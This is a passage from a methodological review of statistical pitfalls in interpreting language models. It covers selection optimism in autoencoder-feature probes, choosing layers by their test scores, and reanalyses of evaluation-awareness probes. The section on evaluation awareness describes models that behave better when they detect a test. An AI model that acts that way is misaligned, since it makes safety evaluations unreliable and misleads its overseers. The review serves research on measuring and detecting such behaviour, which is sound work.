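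Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 binary classification datasets. They ranked features by the difference between class means on the training prompts, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They chose its penalty on validation data and measured AUROC on separate test sets, which had 1,945 examples on average and never fewer than 100.

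They also used validation data to choose between methods. They began with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added the autoencoder probes to the options and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC measures how much the autoencoder probes would help someone who can't see the test labels.

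With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding an option can worsen the result if that option scores best on the validation data by chance. Average performance also did not improve when training examples were scarce or the classes were unequal in size. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the autoencoder probes did worse on average when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

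Kantamneni and colleagues disclose in an appendix that they used average test AUROC to choose the autoencoders and the number of features to keep. This leak is small because luck has little influence on an average over 113 datasets. Even if every test set had only 100 examples, split evenly between the classes, and the probes were at chance, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.005, assuming the datasets are independent. The leak also favors the autoencoder probes, which still did worse than the ordinary probes, so it doesn't threaten the conclusion. The choice of layer may have favored the ordinary probes, since it was the layer where they did best.

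A weak baseline distorted the results more than this leak did. Kantamneni and colleagues first let the autoencoder probes use every token in the prompt while the ordinary probes used only the last one. The share of datasets on which the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could use every token too, the share fell to 8.7%.

Several individual features predicted the labels for the wrong reason. One feature distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The test set had the same quirk, so the feature did predict the labels of new examples, even though it was unrelated to who wrote the text.

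Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature responded to the English words, and testing it only on English sentences could not show whether it responded to the words or the concept.

### From association to effect

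Researchers often name an autoencoder feature after whatever is most common among the inputs that activate it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether such a name also describes what the feature does in the model. Its experiments used autoencoders with 6,144 or 8,192 features, trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Of 1,200 passages from Wikipedia articles, 60% were used to train the autoencoders, 20% to assign a concept to each feature, and 20% to test the effect of removing that feature. Each part was a continuous block of the original text, so the parts contained different articles.

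Here, a concept is a token that the model might predict next. A feature's enrichment for a token is the token's frequency when the feature is active, divided by its frequency in the text overall. The researchers accepted features with an enrichment above 4 and selected the 150 most enriched in each setting.

To check the criterion, they applied it to 16 null features, four in each setting. These were random directions, scrambled or noisy copies of real features, and features that were almost never active. The criterion rejected all 16, but none had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features behind the copies had values between 137 and 187. The researchers acknowledge that rejecting such easy cases is a weak test of the criterion.

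In the main test, which used the last 20% of the text, the researchers subtracted each selected feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They counted a feature as supported if predictions of its token got worse and the decline exceeded that for other predictions by at least 1.96 standard errors. For comparison, they removed features that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different top token, and measured the effect on predictions of the selected feature's token.

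Of the 405 selected features that could be tested, 45% passed the removal test, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The share of selected features that passed ranged from 24% to 58% across the four settings. Enrichment in one set of articles is therefore good evidence about a feature's effect in others, but more than half of the selected features failed.

The study could not test 195 of the 600 selected features, nearly all because their token was too rare in the last part of the text, which was used for testing. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article in the selection text and never in the test text. If the features with rare tokens count as unsupported, the overall share of supported features falls to 31%. A random split of the passages would probably have put pieces of the Townsend article in both the selection and test text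 and hidden the problem, as near-copies of a prompt do in a probing study when they fall on both sides of the split.

A failed test doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. The researchers checked the test's sensitivity with directions that should strongly affect the chosen token, computed from the model's gradients. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two Pythia-160M settings but only 7% in one of the Pythia-410M settings, so failures there are weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. In the Pythia-160M settings, removal supported 40% of the selected features and none of the controls. Across all four settings, activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them, and 30% had no support from either intervention.

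The researchers wrote their analysis plan before the first comparison with controls, but changed several parts after seeing the results. The first version gave 46% for selected features and 7% for controls, so the large gap doesn't depend on the revisions. The very low control rate depends partly on the revisions and partly on a rule that combines up to three controls per feature. Using only the first control gives a rate of 2%.

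Noise in the data is not the only reason why selected features fail such tests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based on observed activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Let F(x) be the model's output for activation vector x, for example the log-probability of an answer. Ordinary prompts reveal F only at the activations they produce. Suppose ζ is a vector perpendicular to every difference between those activations, and x₁ is one of the activations. Then the function

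G(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

has the same value as F on every prompt. A correlation, a difference in class means or a probe weight is therefore the same for both functions. But if an intervention adds a vector u to the activations, its effect under G differs from its effect under F by ζ·u. If u has any component outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, some choice of ζ gives this difference any size and either sign.

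Guo and colleagues compare prompts within small groups that share a task, an answer and a length. No group in their evaluation data has more than 11 prompts, so the activations in a group vary in at most ten directions, and almost all of a typical edit lies outside those directions. A larger sample covers more directions, but a probe can still mislead because its weight for a feature reflects everything that tends to change with that feature, whereas an intervention changes only the feature.

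Researchers with access to the model can avoid this limitation by computing gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested interventions on another 1,755, using four model-autoencoder pairs. When removing a feature had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe may have done worse partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change when the removed feature was active only on earlier tokens.

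In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the general pattern also held on the separate prompts. Removing sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than removing sets chosen by correlation or probe weight.

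### Different neurons, same accuracy

When a researcher ranks neurons on training data and scores the top k on test data, a high score shows that this set predicts the concept on new prompts of the same kind, but other sets might do just as well. Suppose 100 of a layer's 4,096 neurons carry the concept equally well, each with class means half a standard deviation apart. The rest carry no information about it, and all neurons have independent noise. A researcher ranks all 4,096 on 100 training prompts per class and keeps the top 20.

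Nearly all of the selected neurons will come from the informative 100, but which ones are selected depends on chance. If a second researcher selects 20 neurons using different prompts, the two lists will have only four in common on average. Yet a probe that adds up the activations of the neurons in either list will be about 87% accurate on new prompts. Both researchers can correctly report that their neurons predict the concept, but they would be wrong to say that the concept is located in those 20.

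Real lists of top-ranked neurons can be just as unstable. In one study of hallucination probes, the top-20 lists from different folds shared only four neurons. Comparing a list's accuracy with that of the same number of randomly chosen neurons shows how much of the accuracy depends on the ranking.

Even the list of candidate autoencoder features can change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders several times on the same activations from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models they studied, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

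They traced this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations, which each autoencoder reconstructs from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. Those features were ranked by their importance to the model's predictions, and features ranked by a concept might be more or less stable. Even with the correction, 32% to 56% of all features had no match in a second run. Someone who trains a new autoencoder on the same layer may therefore be unable to find the feature a paper names, even if the paper's probe works well on new prompts.

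## Layers chosen by their test score

A layer is much easier to find again than an autoencoder feature, because a published model has a few dozen layers in a fixed order. Researchers usually choose one with a layer sweep, in which they train a probe at every layer and plot the test scores. The sweep becomes a selection step when they report the highest score as the probe's accuracy, or name the layer with that score as the place where the model holds the concept.

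### Measuring what the choice adds

The simplest way to measure the effect is to choose the layer twice, once on validation data and once on test data, and compare the two test scores. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, did this for neural networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. These are not language models, but researchers probe them in the same way. For each network, Jeon and colleagues trained a linear probe at every internal stage and computed

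selection penalty = highest test score at any stage − test score of the stage with the best validation score.

The penalty can't be negative, because the search for the highest test score includes the stage chosen on validation data. It combines selection optimism with a real difference in quality between the two stages. Suppose the stage with the highest test score has true accuracy a₁ and error e₁, and the validation-chosen stage has a₂ and e₂. The penalty is then (a₁ − a₂) + (e₁ − e₂). The second stage was chosen without the test data, so e₂ averages zero and the second bracket averages to the selection optimism. The first bracket is the difference in quality, so a small or unrepresentative validation set can produce a large penalty even if the highest test score is hardly inflated.

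Jeon and colleagues measured the penalty for six networks, each with trained and with random weights, on three datasets. The penalty averaged 0.034 across these 36 cases, with a maximum of 0.191, and rounded to 0.000 in ten of them.

Choosing the layer by test score most clearly affected the claim that an intermediate layer holds more information than the output layer. A researcher who chooses this way can never find the opposite, because the output layer is one of the candidates and the chosen layer can at worst tie with it. In 9 of the 36 cases, the layer with the best test score beat the output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer. For a network called LuMamba on data about Alzheimer's disease, the test-chosen layer beat the output layer by 0.006, while the validation-chosen layer trailed it by 0.139. Four of the nine leads were below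 0.01, so a cautious reader might have ignored them anyway, but one was 0.105.

Jeon and colleagues call these nine findings artefacts of choosing on the test data. That is a little strong. A poor validation choice shows that someone choosing without the test labels would have done better to use the output stage, but it doesn't prove that every intermediate stage is worse than the output. In 11 other cases, the intermediate stage kept its lead. The largest lead, 0.202, was almost as large (0.183) in the same network with random weights, so it came from the network's design rather than its training.

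### Smaller effects in language models

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They trained probes at 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using eleven tasks with about 800 examples each. They divided the words into three folds and chose the layer for each fold by its accuracy on the other two. Taking the peak of the accuracy curve across layers instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

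They acknowledge that the test labels still have some influence on their choice of layer. The layer for fold C depends on accuracies measured on folds A and B, but the probe tested on A was trained on B and C. The true optimism may therefore be slightly larger than they measured. Before running the study, they had committed to restating their preliminary results if the average optimism exceeded 0.03 and rose clearly with model depth, but it did neither.

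The paper's main claim compares models of different sizes, so differences in depth could bias it. When the prompt asks about a word's spelling, a probe at the end of the prompt becomes more accurate, and this gain is larger in larger models. In prompts without worked examples, the gain grows by 0.09 to 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the task. The preliminary runs had searched every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances to score high by luck. Using 12 layers for every model removed that advantage, and even the smallest of these increases is about five times the largest optimism from choosing layers by test score.

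Changing the baseline mattered far more than changing the layer. When the prompt contained no question, probes seemed to keep half of their last-letter signal relative to always guessing the most common answer, but they kept none relative to a predictor given only the word's length and the set of letters in it.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, which sound plausible but are false. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets with 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The table shows the average AUROC for each way of choosing the layer.

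| Layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of five probes, at the layers ranked highest by cross-validation on training data | 0.954 |
| Best single layer by test score | 0.952 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Random layer | 0.918 |

Averaging five probes improves predictions by itself, and this gain could hide some inflation in the single-layer score, so the first two rows don't show that choosing on the test data is harmless. Lee and colleagues checked this more directly by repeating the analysis with nested cross-validation, which changed the estimates by at most 0.010. In this study, taking a random layer would lower the score by more than choosing on the test data could raise it.

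The best layer was also fairly stable. It was layer 18 for one model on all three datasets, and it stayed within a range of three layers for each of the others. The best neurons were not stable in the study by Lee and colleagues, who ranked neurons with a probe whose penalty pushes most weights to zero. As mentioned earlier, their top-20 lists from different folds shared only four neurons. The ranking did find useful neurons, since a new probe on the top 100 scored 0.919, compared with 0.840 for a probe on 100 random neurons.

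Di Cicco asked whether a model's activations predict that it is about to write correct code. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, received 444 programming tasks and solved 40% of them at the first attempt. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty by nested cross-validation over 50 random splits, and the average AUROC was 0.881.

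The search covered only the last eight of the model's 36 layers, and those eight had cross-validated scores between 0.873 and 0.878. Because the scores were so close, the chosen layer changed from split to split. The search chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the other six in at least two.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, by Carmichael (2026), compares probe scores on validation and test data. The probe predicts a model's loss on the next token, and its score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael chose each model's layer on validation data and used the same data for the main results. On a separate test split, 9 of 12 models scored lower. The average absolute change was 4.3% of the score, and the largest drop was from 0.275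 to 0.236.

If each test score were as likely to rise as to fall, at least nine of 12 would fall about 7% of the time, so this result suggests, but does not establish, that the validation scores were optimistic. Carmichael attributes the largest drop to averaging only three random starts of the probe on the test split, compared with seven on the validation split. The model families ranked in the same order on both splits.

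### Why the figures differ

The table compares the studies that measured the effect on an ordinary accuracy or AUROC scale. A window is a five-second stretch of EEG.

| Data | Examples scored | Difference made by the layer choice |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 159 windows from four people | 0.075 on average, up to 0.191 |
| EEG, imagined movement, four classes | 1,152 windows from two people | 0.016 on average, up to 0.042 |
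| EEG, imagined movement, two classes | 2,600 windows | 0.011 on average, up to 0.041 |
| Language models, spelling | About 800 per task | 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task |
| Language models, hallucination | 4,135 to 20,000 | At most 0.010 |

The Alzheimer's data have by far the smallest test set and the largest penalty. Without them, the average penalty over the EEG cases falls from 0.034 to 0.013, similar to the figures for language models. The test set's 159 windows come from only four people, and windows from one person resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 159. A stage that happens to suit these four people may not suit the people in the validation data.

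Test size can't be the whole explanation, since the spelling tasks had fewer examples than either set of movement data. If the 12 layers erred independently and each had a true accuracy of 70%, the expected-maximum calculation would give an optimism of about 2.6 points on 800 examples. Acharya and colleagues measured less than that on every task. One likely reason is that neighbouring layers' errors are strongly correlated, because each layer of a language model only adds to the residual stream it receives. Real differences between layers also reduce the optimism.

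The shape of the curve affects the two parts of the penalty differently. Chance determines which layer scores highest on a flat curve, but choosing the wrong one lowers performance by almost nothing. A wrong choice can lower it much more when the curve is steep. One of the EEG networks had an AUROC of 0.708 at an early stage and 0.507 at its output on the same data, so a misleading validation set could lead to a much lower score.

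In language models, probe scores often change little over a long run of layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reads every model at about 44% of its depth and checks this choice with a sweep across layers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three eighths of the depth upward in two models, and within 0.03 in a third. Across three models and three concepts, the fixed layer scored within 0.006 of the best one. This was still true when the researchers chose the direction at each layer on one held-out split and scored it on another.

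### Finding a signal and locating its peak

Choosing a layer by its test score rarely undermines the claim that a concept can be decoded somewhere in the model. If all eight layers in Di Cicco's search had contained only noise, the best would have reached an AUROC of about 0.54 on 444 tasks, even if their errors were independent. The reported AUROC was much higher, at 0.881. Prompt length is a more serious concern, because longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks. Removing its linear effect from the activations lowered the AUROC to 0.842, a change several times larger than any difference between the layers.

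The claim is less safe when the score is low and the test set is small. In the earlier calculation, the best of 32 noise layers averaged about 57% on 200 prompts, so a peak of 58% would be poor evidence that the concept is decodable at all.

Locating the peak takes much more data than detecting the signal. Di Cicco's curve declines slightly after layer 30, which the paper interprets as a sign that the final layers shift from general meaning towards predicting the next token. But the cross-validated scores fall by only 0.005. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 tasks has a standard error of about 0.018. (The paper's interval of ±0.008 is narrower because it describes the average over 50 splits of the same tasks.) If two layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.018 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.008, which is larger than the decline. Di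 Cicco would have needed about 4,500 tasks for a difference of 0.005 to be twice its standard error. The search also started at layer 29, so an earlier layer might be better.

In Carmichael's results for GPT-2, the best layer moved by a quarter of the network between two analyses, although the top scores were almost the same. In the main analysis, the best of the model's 12 layers was layer 8, with a score of 0.288. In a second analysis with more random starts, it was layer 11, with 0.282. The main analysis considered layers in the last fifth of a model only if they scored highest in its first sweep, which may explain part of the change. Peak layers are also unstable in the evaluation-awareness probes discussed in the next section.

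Claims about a broad range of layers are easier to support. Acharya and colleagues report that the effect of model size appears in the second half of the network and not in the first quarter. In prompts without worked examples, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the gain from asking the question by 0.09 to 0.20 in the later layers and changed it by less than 0.02 in the early ones. They used the highest test score within each range, which is circular, but the difference between the ranges is much larger than the optimism they measured.

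### Comparing models and conditions

Choosing the layer on test data affects a comparison most when the two sides choose their layers by different rules. In the earlier example of 32 independent layers and 200 test prompts, a probe scored at its best layer gains about 7 points over a rival scored at a fixed layer. If both are scored at their best layer, but one model has 80 layers and the other 32, the model with 80 layers gains only about 1 point. Correlation between layers makes both gains smaller.

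Choosing layers by their test score can change the result of a comparison even when both sides do it. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures how much performance a probe trained on textbook-style medical text loses when the same kind of facts appear in other styles, such as notes. Its main results use the layer with the best held-out AUROC for each model and style, and the average loss is 0.095. When the researchers chose the layer using textbook data alone, the loss was 0.160.

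Optimism probably accounts for only part of that difference. A layer that works well on textbook prose may really be worse for notes, and someone with only textbook data couldn't tell. A user of the probe would lose 0.160, while the figure of 0.095 describes how much of the signal remains at some layer.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) has a more extreme example. It compares how often a probe and the model itself can locate a signal injected into the model's activations. At a fixed combination of layers and signal strength, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. When the researchers instead used two random seeds to choose an injection setting that suited the model's own answers, then tested on a third seed, the model reached 89.6%. They disclose that they picked the fixed setting after looking at the whole sweep of settings. The probe's lead at the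 fixed setting is real, but it doesn't show that the model is generally worse at the task.

Comparisons between EEG networks with trained and random weights also varied between runs. Jeon and colleagues measured the difference in two runs, one with stages chosen on test data and one with stages chosen on validation data. The runs disagreed about whether the trained or random network was better in 3 of 18 cases, but they also used different random seeds, so the choice of stage may not be the cause. Results also varied between runs that both chose stages on validation data. One network's advantage from training was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and the two runs picked different ones.

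Choosing layers by their test score is less likely to change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are far apart. Carmichael found a test score of 0.255 for one model with 3 billion parameters and 0.091 for another of the same size. A drop of the size seen elsewhere in that study would not reverse their order.

### When validation data pick a poor layer

Choosing a layer on validation data keeps the choice from inflating the test score, but the chosen layer may still be a bad one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied a standard validation procedure to probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For two of the probes, the procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where most results were weak or close to chance. For these probes, the researchers used later layers chosen with role-play data in their main results and reported the early layers as controls.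 The later layers were not reliably better. One probe scored 0.956 on one evaluation and 0.000 on another, where its direction pointed the wrong way.

The criterion used to choose a layer on validation data also matters. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing a layer, with up to 9,000 training and 1,000 validation examples per dataset. Picking the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss worked well for question answering, with an average AUROC of 0.725 on a Llama model and 0.846 on a Mistral model. For summaries it gave 0.591 and 0.712, while the best method reached 0.608 and 0.771. Part of the problem may be that the layer with the lowest loss does not always have the highest AUROC.

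Wang and colleagues' own method did best on summaries. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy at each layer and picks the layer at the first clear peak. It uses no labels, so it can't pick a layer because it scored well on the test set by chance. But they devised the method after examining how this estimate changes across layers on their question-answering benchmarks, then tested it on those same benchmarks. The summarization results are therefore better evidence for the method.

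A validation set can also be too small to support any choice. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, chose one layer per model on validation responses, without using the final test data. It warns against treating the chosen layers' validation scores as independent confirmation. To estimate the uncertainty of those scores, the researchers repeatedly resampled the validation data, and in one analysis 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained only one of the two classes. A class that occurs in just one of the resampled units would be absent from about that share of resamples, so the choice of layer may have depended on a single unit.

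### How common is the practice?

Kriegeskorte and colleagues estimated how common circular analysis was in brain imaging by surveying a year of papers. There seems to be no comparable survey of language-model probes, so the share of published probes whose layer was chosen on test data is unknown.

In recent papers, Bajwa and Poesio, Li and colleagues, and Di Cicco all chose layers without the test labels. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier probing study that also chose layers using its training set. The main results of the study of medical text, and Jalal-Kamali's headline figure for clarifying questions, come from whichever layer scored best on the test data. We can't tell from these papers how common each practice is, because authors who describe their layer selection in detail are probably more careful about it than most.

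In older work on hallucination probes, researchers often didn't test every layer. According to Wang and colleagues, many used a fixed layer, usually the middle one, or tried a handful, such as every fifth layer. If a paper says only "we use layer 16", readers can't tell whether the researchers chose that layer before seeing test scores. This problem would probably come up often in an audit, as it did in the brain-imaging survey.

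## Evaluation-awareness scores that take the maximum over layers

In most of the language-model studies above, choosing a layer by its test score changed the result by a point or two. Research on evaluation awareness depends more heavily on that choice, because researchers use the highest score over all layers as their measurement and compare it between models.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether somebody is testing it or using it for a real task. A model that behaves better when it notices a test would make safety evaluations unreliable. Asking the model whether it is being tested brings up the idea of testing, so some researchers look for the answer in its activations instead. Two groups used nearly the same probe to study how evaluation awareness changes with model size and reached opposite conclusions. Noël (2026) reanalysed both studies in *A Probe Direction Is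 a Property of Its Prompt*.

### How the score is computed

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues. They wrote about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. Each question goes through the model twice, once followed by the letter for yes and once by the letter for no. If aᵢ and bᵢ are a layer's activation vectors at those two letters for question i, the direction for that layer is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all questions, scaled to length 1.

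The researchers then test the direction on 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark. Half carry the label "evaluation" and half "deployment", meaning ordinary use. A prompt's score is the average score of its tokens along the direction. This gives one AUROC per layer, and the summary for the model is

S = the maximum over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

A value of 0 means chance performance and 0.5 means perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, an AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as 0.7.

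The 400 scoring labels don't affect the weights of any direction, so fitting the directions isn't circular. But the same labels are used to choose which layer represents the model and to decide whether a high score along the direction means "evaluation" or "deployment". Nguyen and colleagues say that AUROC on this benchmark was their selection criterion. Their direction reached 0.816 at layer 23 of an 80-layer model, while random directions at the same layer scored 0.517. This comparison doesn't account for the search over layers, because the random directions were scored at the layer chosen for the real one. They also tested the chosen probe on other datasets, which is better evidence.

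*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports layer-by-layer results for the same kind of direction on the same benchmark. For Phi-3 Medium, the highest AUROC is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.22. The maximum of |AUROC − 0.5| would therefore come from a layer at 0.22, where prompts labeled "deployment" score higher on the evaluation direction than prompts labeled "evaluation". Even with only 100 prompts per class, 0.22 is almost seven standard deviations below chance, so this isn't luck. The direction separates the two classes well but in the wrong order, which suggests that it is picking up some other difference between them.

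### Opposite claims about size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the score rises with model size according to a power law. They studied models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1) and plotted the best probe of each model. They count 15 models but name only ten from these families. The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models, which they left out of the main analysis.

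Chaudhary and colleagues also chose to leave out Qwen after seeing the scores. They cite reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training, but they also give anomalous results as a reason, and their appendix notes that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size as expected. Excluding a model family because it breaks the trend makes the trend look more general than it is, and correcting for the choice of layers cannot fix that.

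Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, kept Qwen and studied more sizes per family. The table shows results for the two families where Manek found a trend. Depth is the best layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth of that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
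| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |

In their middle layers, the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.873 and the one with 3 billion scored 0.694. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size is about −0.55. Manek concluded that no general power law holds, and that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones.

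The height and position of the peak both come from the 400 scoring prompts. Manek adds that an AUROC should be read only as separability "up to polarity", because the direction comes from answer letters while the scores average over all tokens. This is a fair reason to ignore the sign, but it also implies that a high score along the direction doesn't reliably mean "more like an evaluation".

### What luck in the search can add

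Noël applied a different correction to each study. For the study by Chaudhary and colleagues, it is a layer-selection floor, the value of S that a search over layers would reach if no layer carried any signal. This floor depends on the effective number of layers, which ranged from 4.0 to 44.5 across the models.

The normal approximation used earlier gives a rough estimate of its size. With 200 prompts in each class, the AUROC of a layer without signal has a standard deviation of about 0.029. The largest deviation from 0.5 in either direction averages about 0.04 for four independent layers and 0.07 for 44.5.

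The floor was 30% of the reported score for the median model, but subtracting each model's floor only lowered the correlation between score and model size from 0.600 to 0.561. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not change the correlation, so only the part of the floor that changes with size matters. Larger models tend to have a higher floor, but the correlation between floor and size was just 0.146.

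The floor assumes that every layer is pure noise, but luck adds less to the maximum when one layer really is better than the rest. The scores of individual models are therefore probably inflated by less than 30%, and circular selection of layers doesn't explain the trend.

The trend was never very precise, though, so "predictably" is a strong word for it. A correlation of 0.600 means size accounts for 36% of the variation in scores. With 15 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.85, but models from one family aren't independent.

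### Directions built from shuffled labels

For Manek's study, Noël could run a more demanding check, because Manek had released the direction vectors and the contrasting questions. It asks how high S would be for a direction that had nothing to do with evaluation. Noël gave each question a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and computed

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

A negative sign swaps the yes and no answers for that question. The prompts, activations and averaging stay the same, but the yes and no answers no longer fall consistently on opposite sides. Noël then ran the usual search over layers for each shuffled direction, allowing either sign, on the 400 prompts with their true labels. The floor is the average over 200 repetitions.

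The calculation covered four Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Manek's released code formats the prompts in two ways and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers, so Noël tested both. Across the eight combinations of model and format, the floor was between 70% and 116% of the published score.

The 7-billion-parameter model's published score of 0.190 was below its floor under both formats (0.220 and 0.203). Each of the three smaller models scored at least two standard deviations above its floor under only one of the two formats. For example, the smallest model's published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above its floor under one format and 0.18 standard deviations above it under the other.

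These floors are much higher than a lucky choice of layer would produce. By the rough calculation above, luck would account for 0.04 to 0.07, but the shuffled directions for these two models averaged 0.15 to 0.22. Most of the difference arises because the two classes of prompt look so different that almost any direction separates them to some extent.

Noël gives a short argument for this. Let δ be the vector from one class average to the other, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, and D the number of neurons. Along a random direction, the squared distance between the class averages is |δ|²/D on average, and the variance within a class is tr(Σ)/D, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the neurons' variances. D cancels, so the typical separation in standard deviations is

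d′ ≈ √(|δ|² / tr(Σ)), and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the models tested, the ratio under the square root was hundreds of times larger than it would be if the classes differed along only one direction. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, picking the better sign would give only about 0.52. Noël treats the formula as a guide to the order of magnitude, since it doesn't predict which models score higher.

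The layer-selection floor measures selection optimism, the inflation in AUROC from choosing the layer and sign on the same prompts used for scoring. This inflation shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and a researcher could remove it by choosing the layer and sign on half of the 400 prompts and measuring AUROC on the other half. The shuffled-label floor also includes this inflation, but it mostly measures how easily a direction with no relevant content can separate the benchmark's classes. Adding more prompts of the same kind or splitting them would not lower this floor much, because a shuffled-label direction that separates the classes in one half will usually separate them in the other.

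Scoring above the layer-selection floor is therefore weak evidence that Chaudhary and colleagues measured evaluation awareness. The shuffled-label check on their results would have required their contrasting questions and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Noël did not attempt it.

The problem extends beyond this concept. Noël ran the shuffled-label comparison on new directions for evaluation awareness and refusal. For refusal, the scoring prompts are harmful and harmless instructions. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by two standard deviations.

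### Where the peak lies

To test Manek's claim about depth, Noël repeatedly resampled the scoring prompts with replacement, recomputed the AUROC at each layer and recorded the layer with the highest AUROC. These top layers spanned 26% of the network for the median model, or about seven layers out of 28, and 83% for the least stable one. The number of different top layers per model ranged from one to 11.

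Noël concludes that this design can't determine the depth of the peak. That is convincing for a model like Qwen 7B, whose peak ranged over more than a third of the network, but less so for the difference between a depth of 0.97 at 3 billion parameters and 0.02 at 14 billion. That difference is far wider than the median span, so the sampling of prompts alone would not produce it unless those two models are among the unstable ones.

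The very early peaks have another problem. Qwen 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is layer 1 by Manek's definition. Manek recorded the activations that enter each layer, and those entering layer 1 are the token embeddings, fixed vectors that don't depend on the rest of the prompt. At the answer letter, the activation is the vector for "A" or "B", regardless of the question before it. If the layers are numbered as described, the direction at layer 1 can't contain anything about evaluation. The score of 0.754 would then come entirely from which tokens the 400 prompts contain, and the early peak would not show that large models recognize a test sooner.

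### Thirty-six wordings

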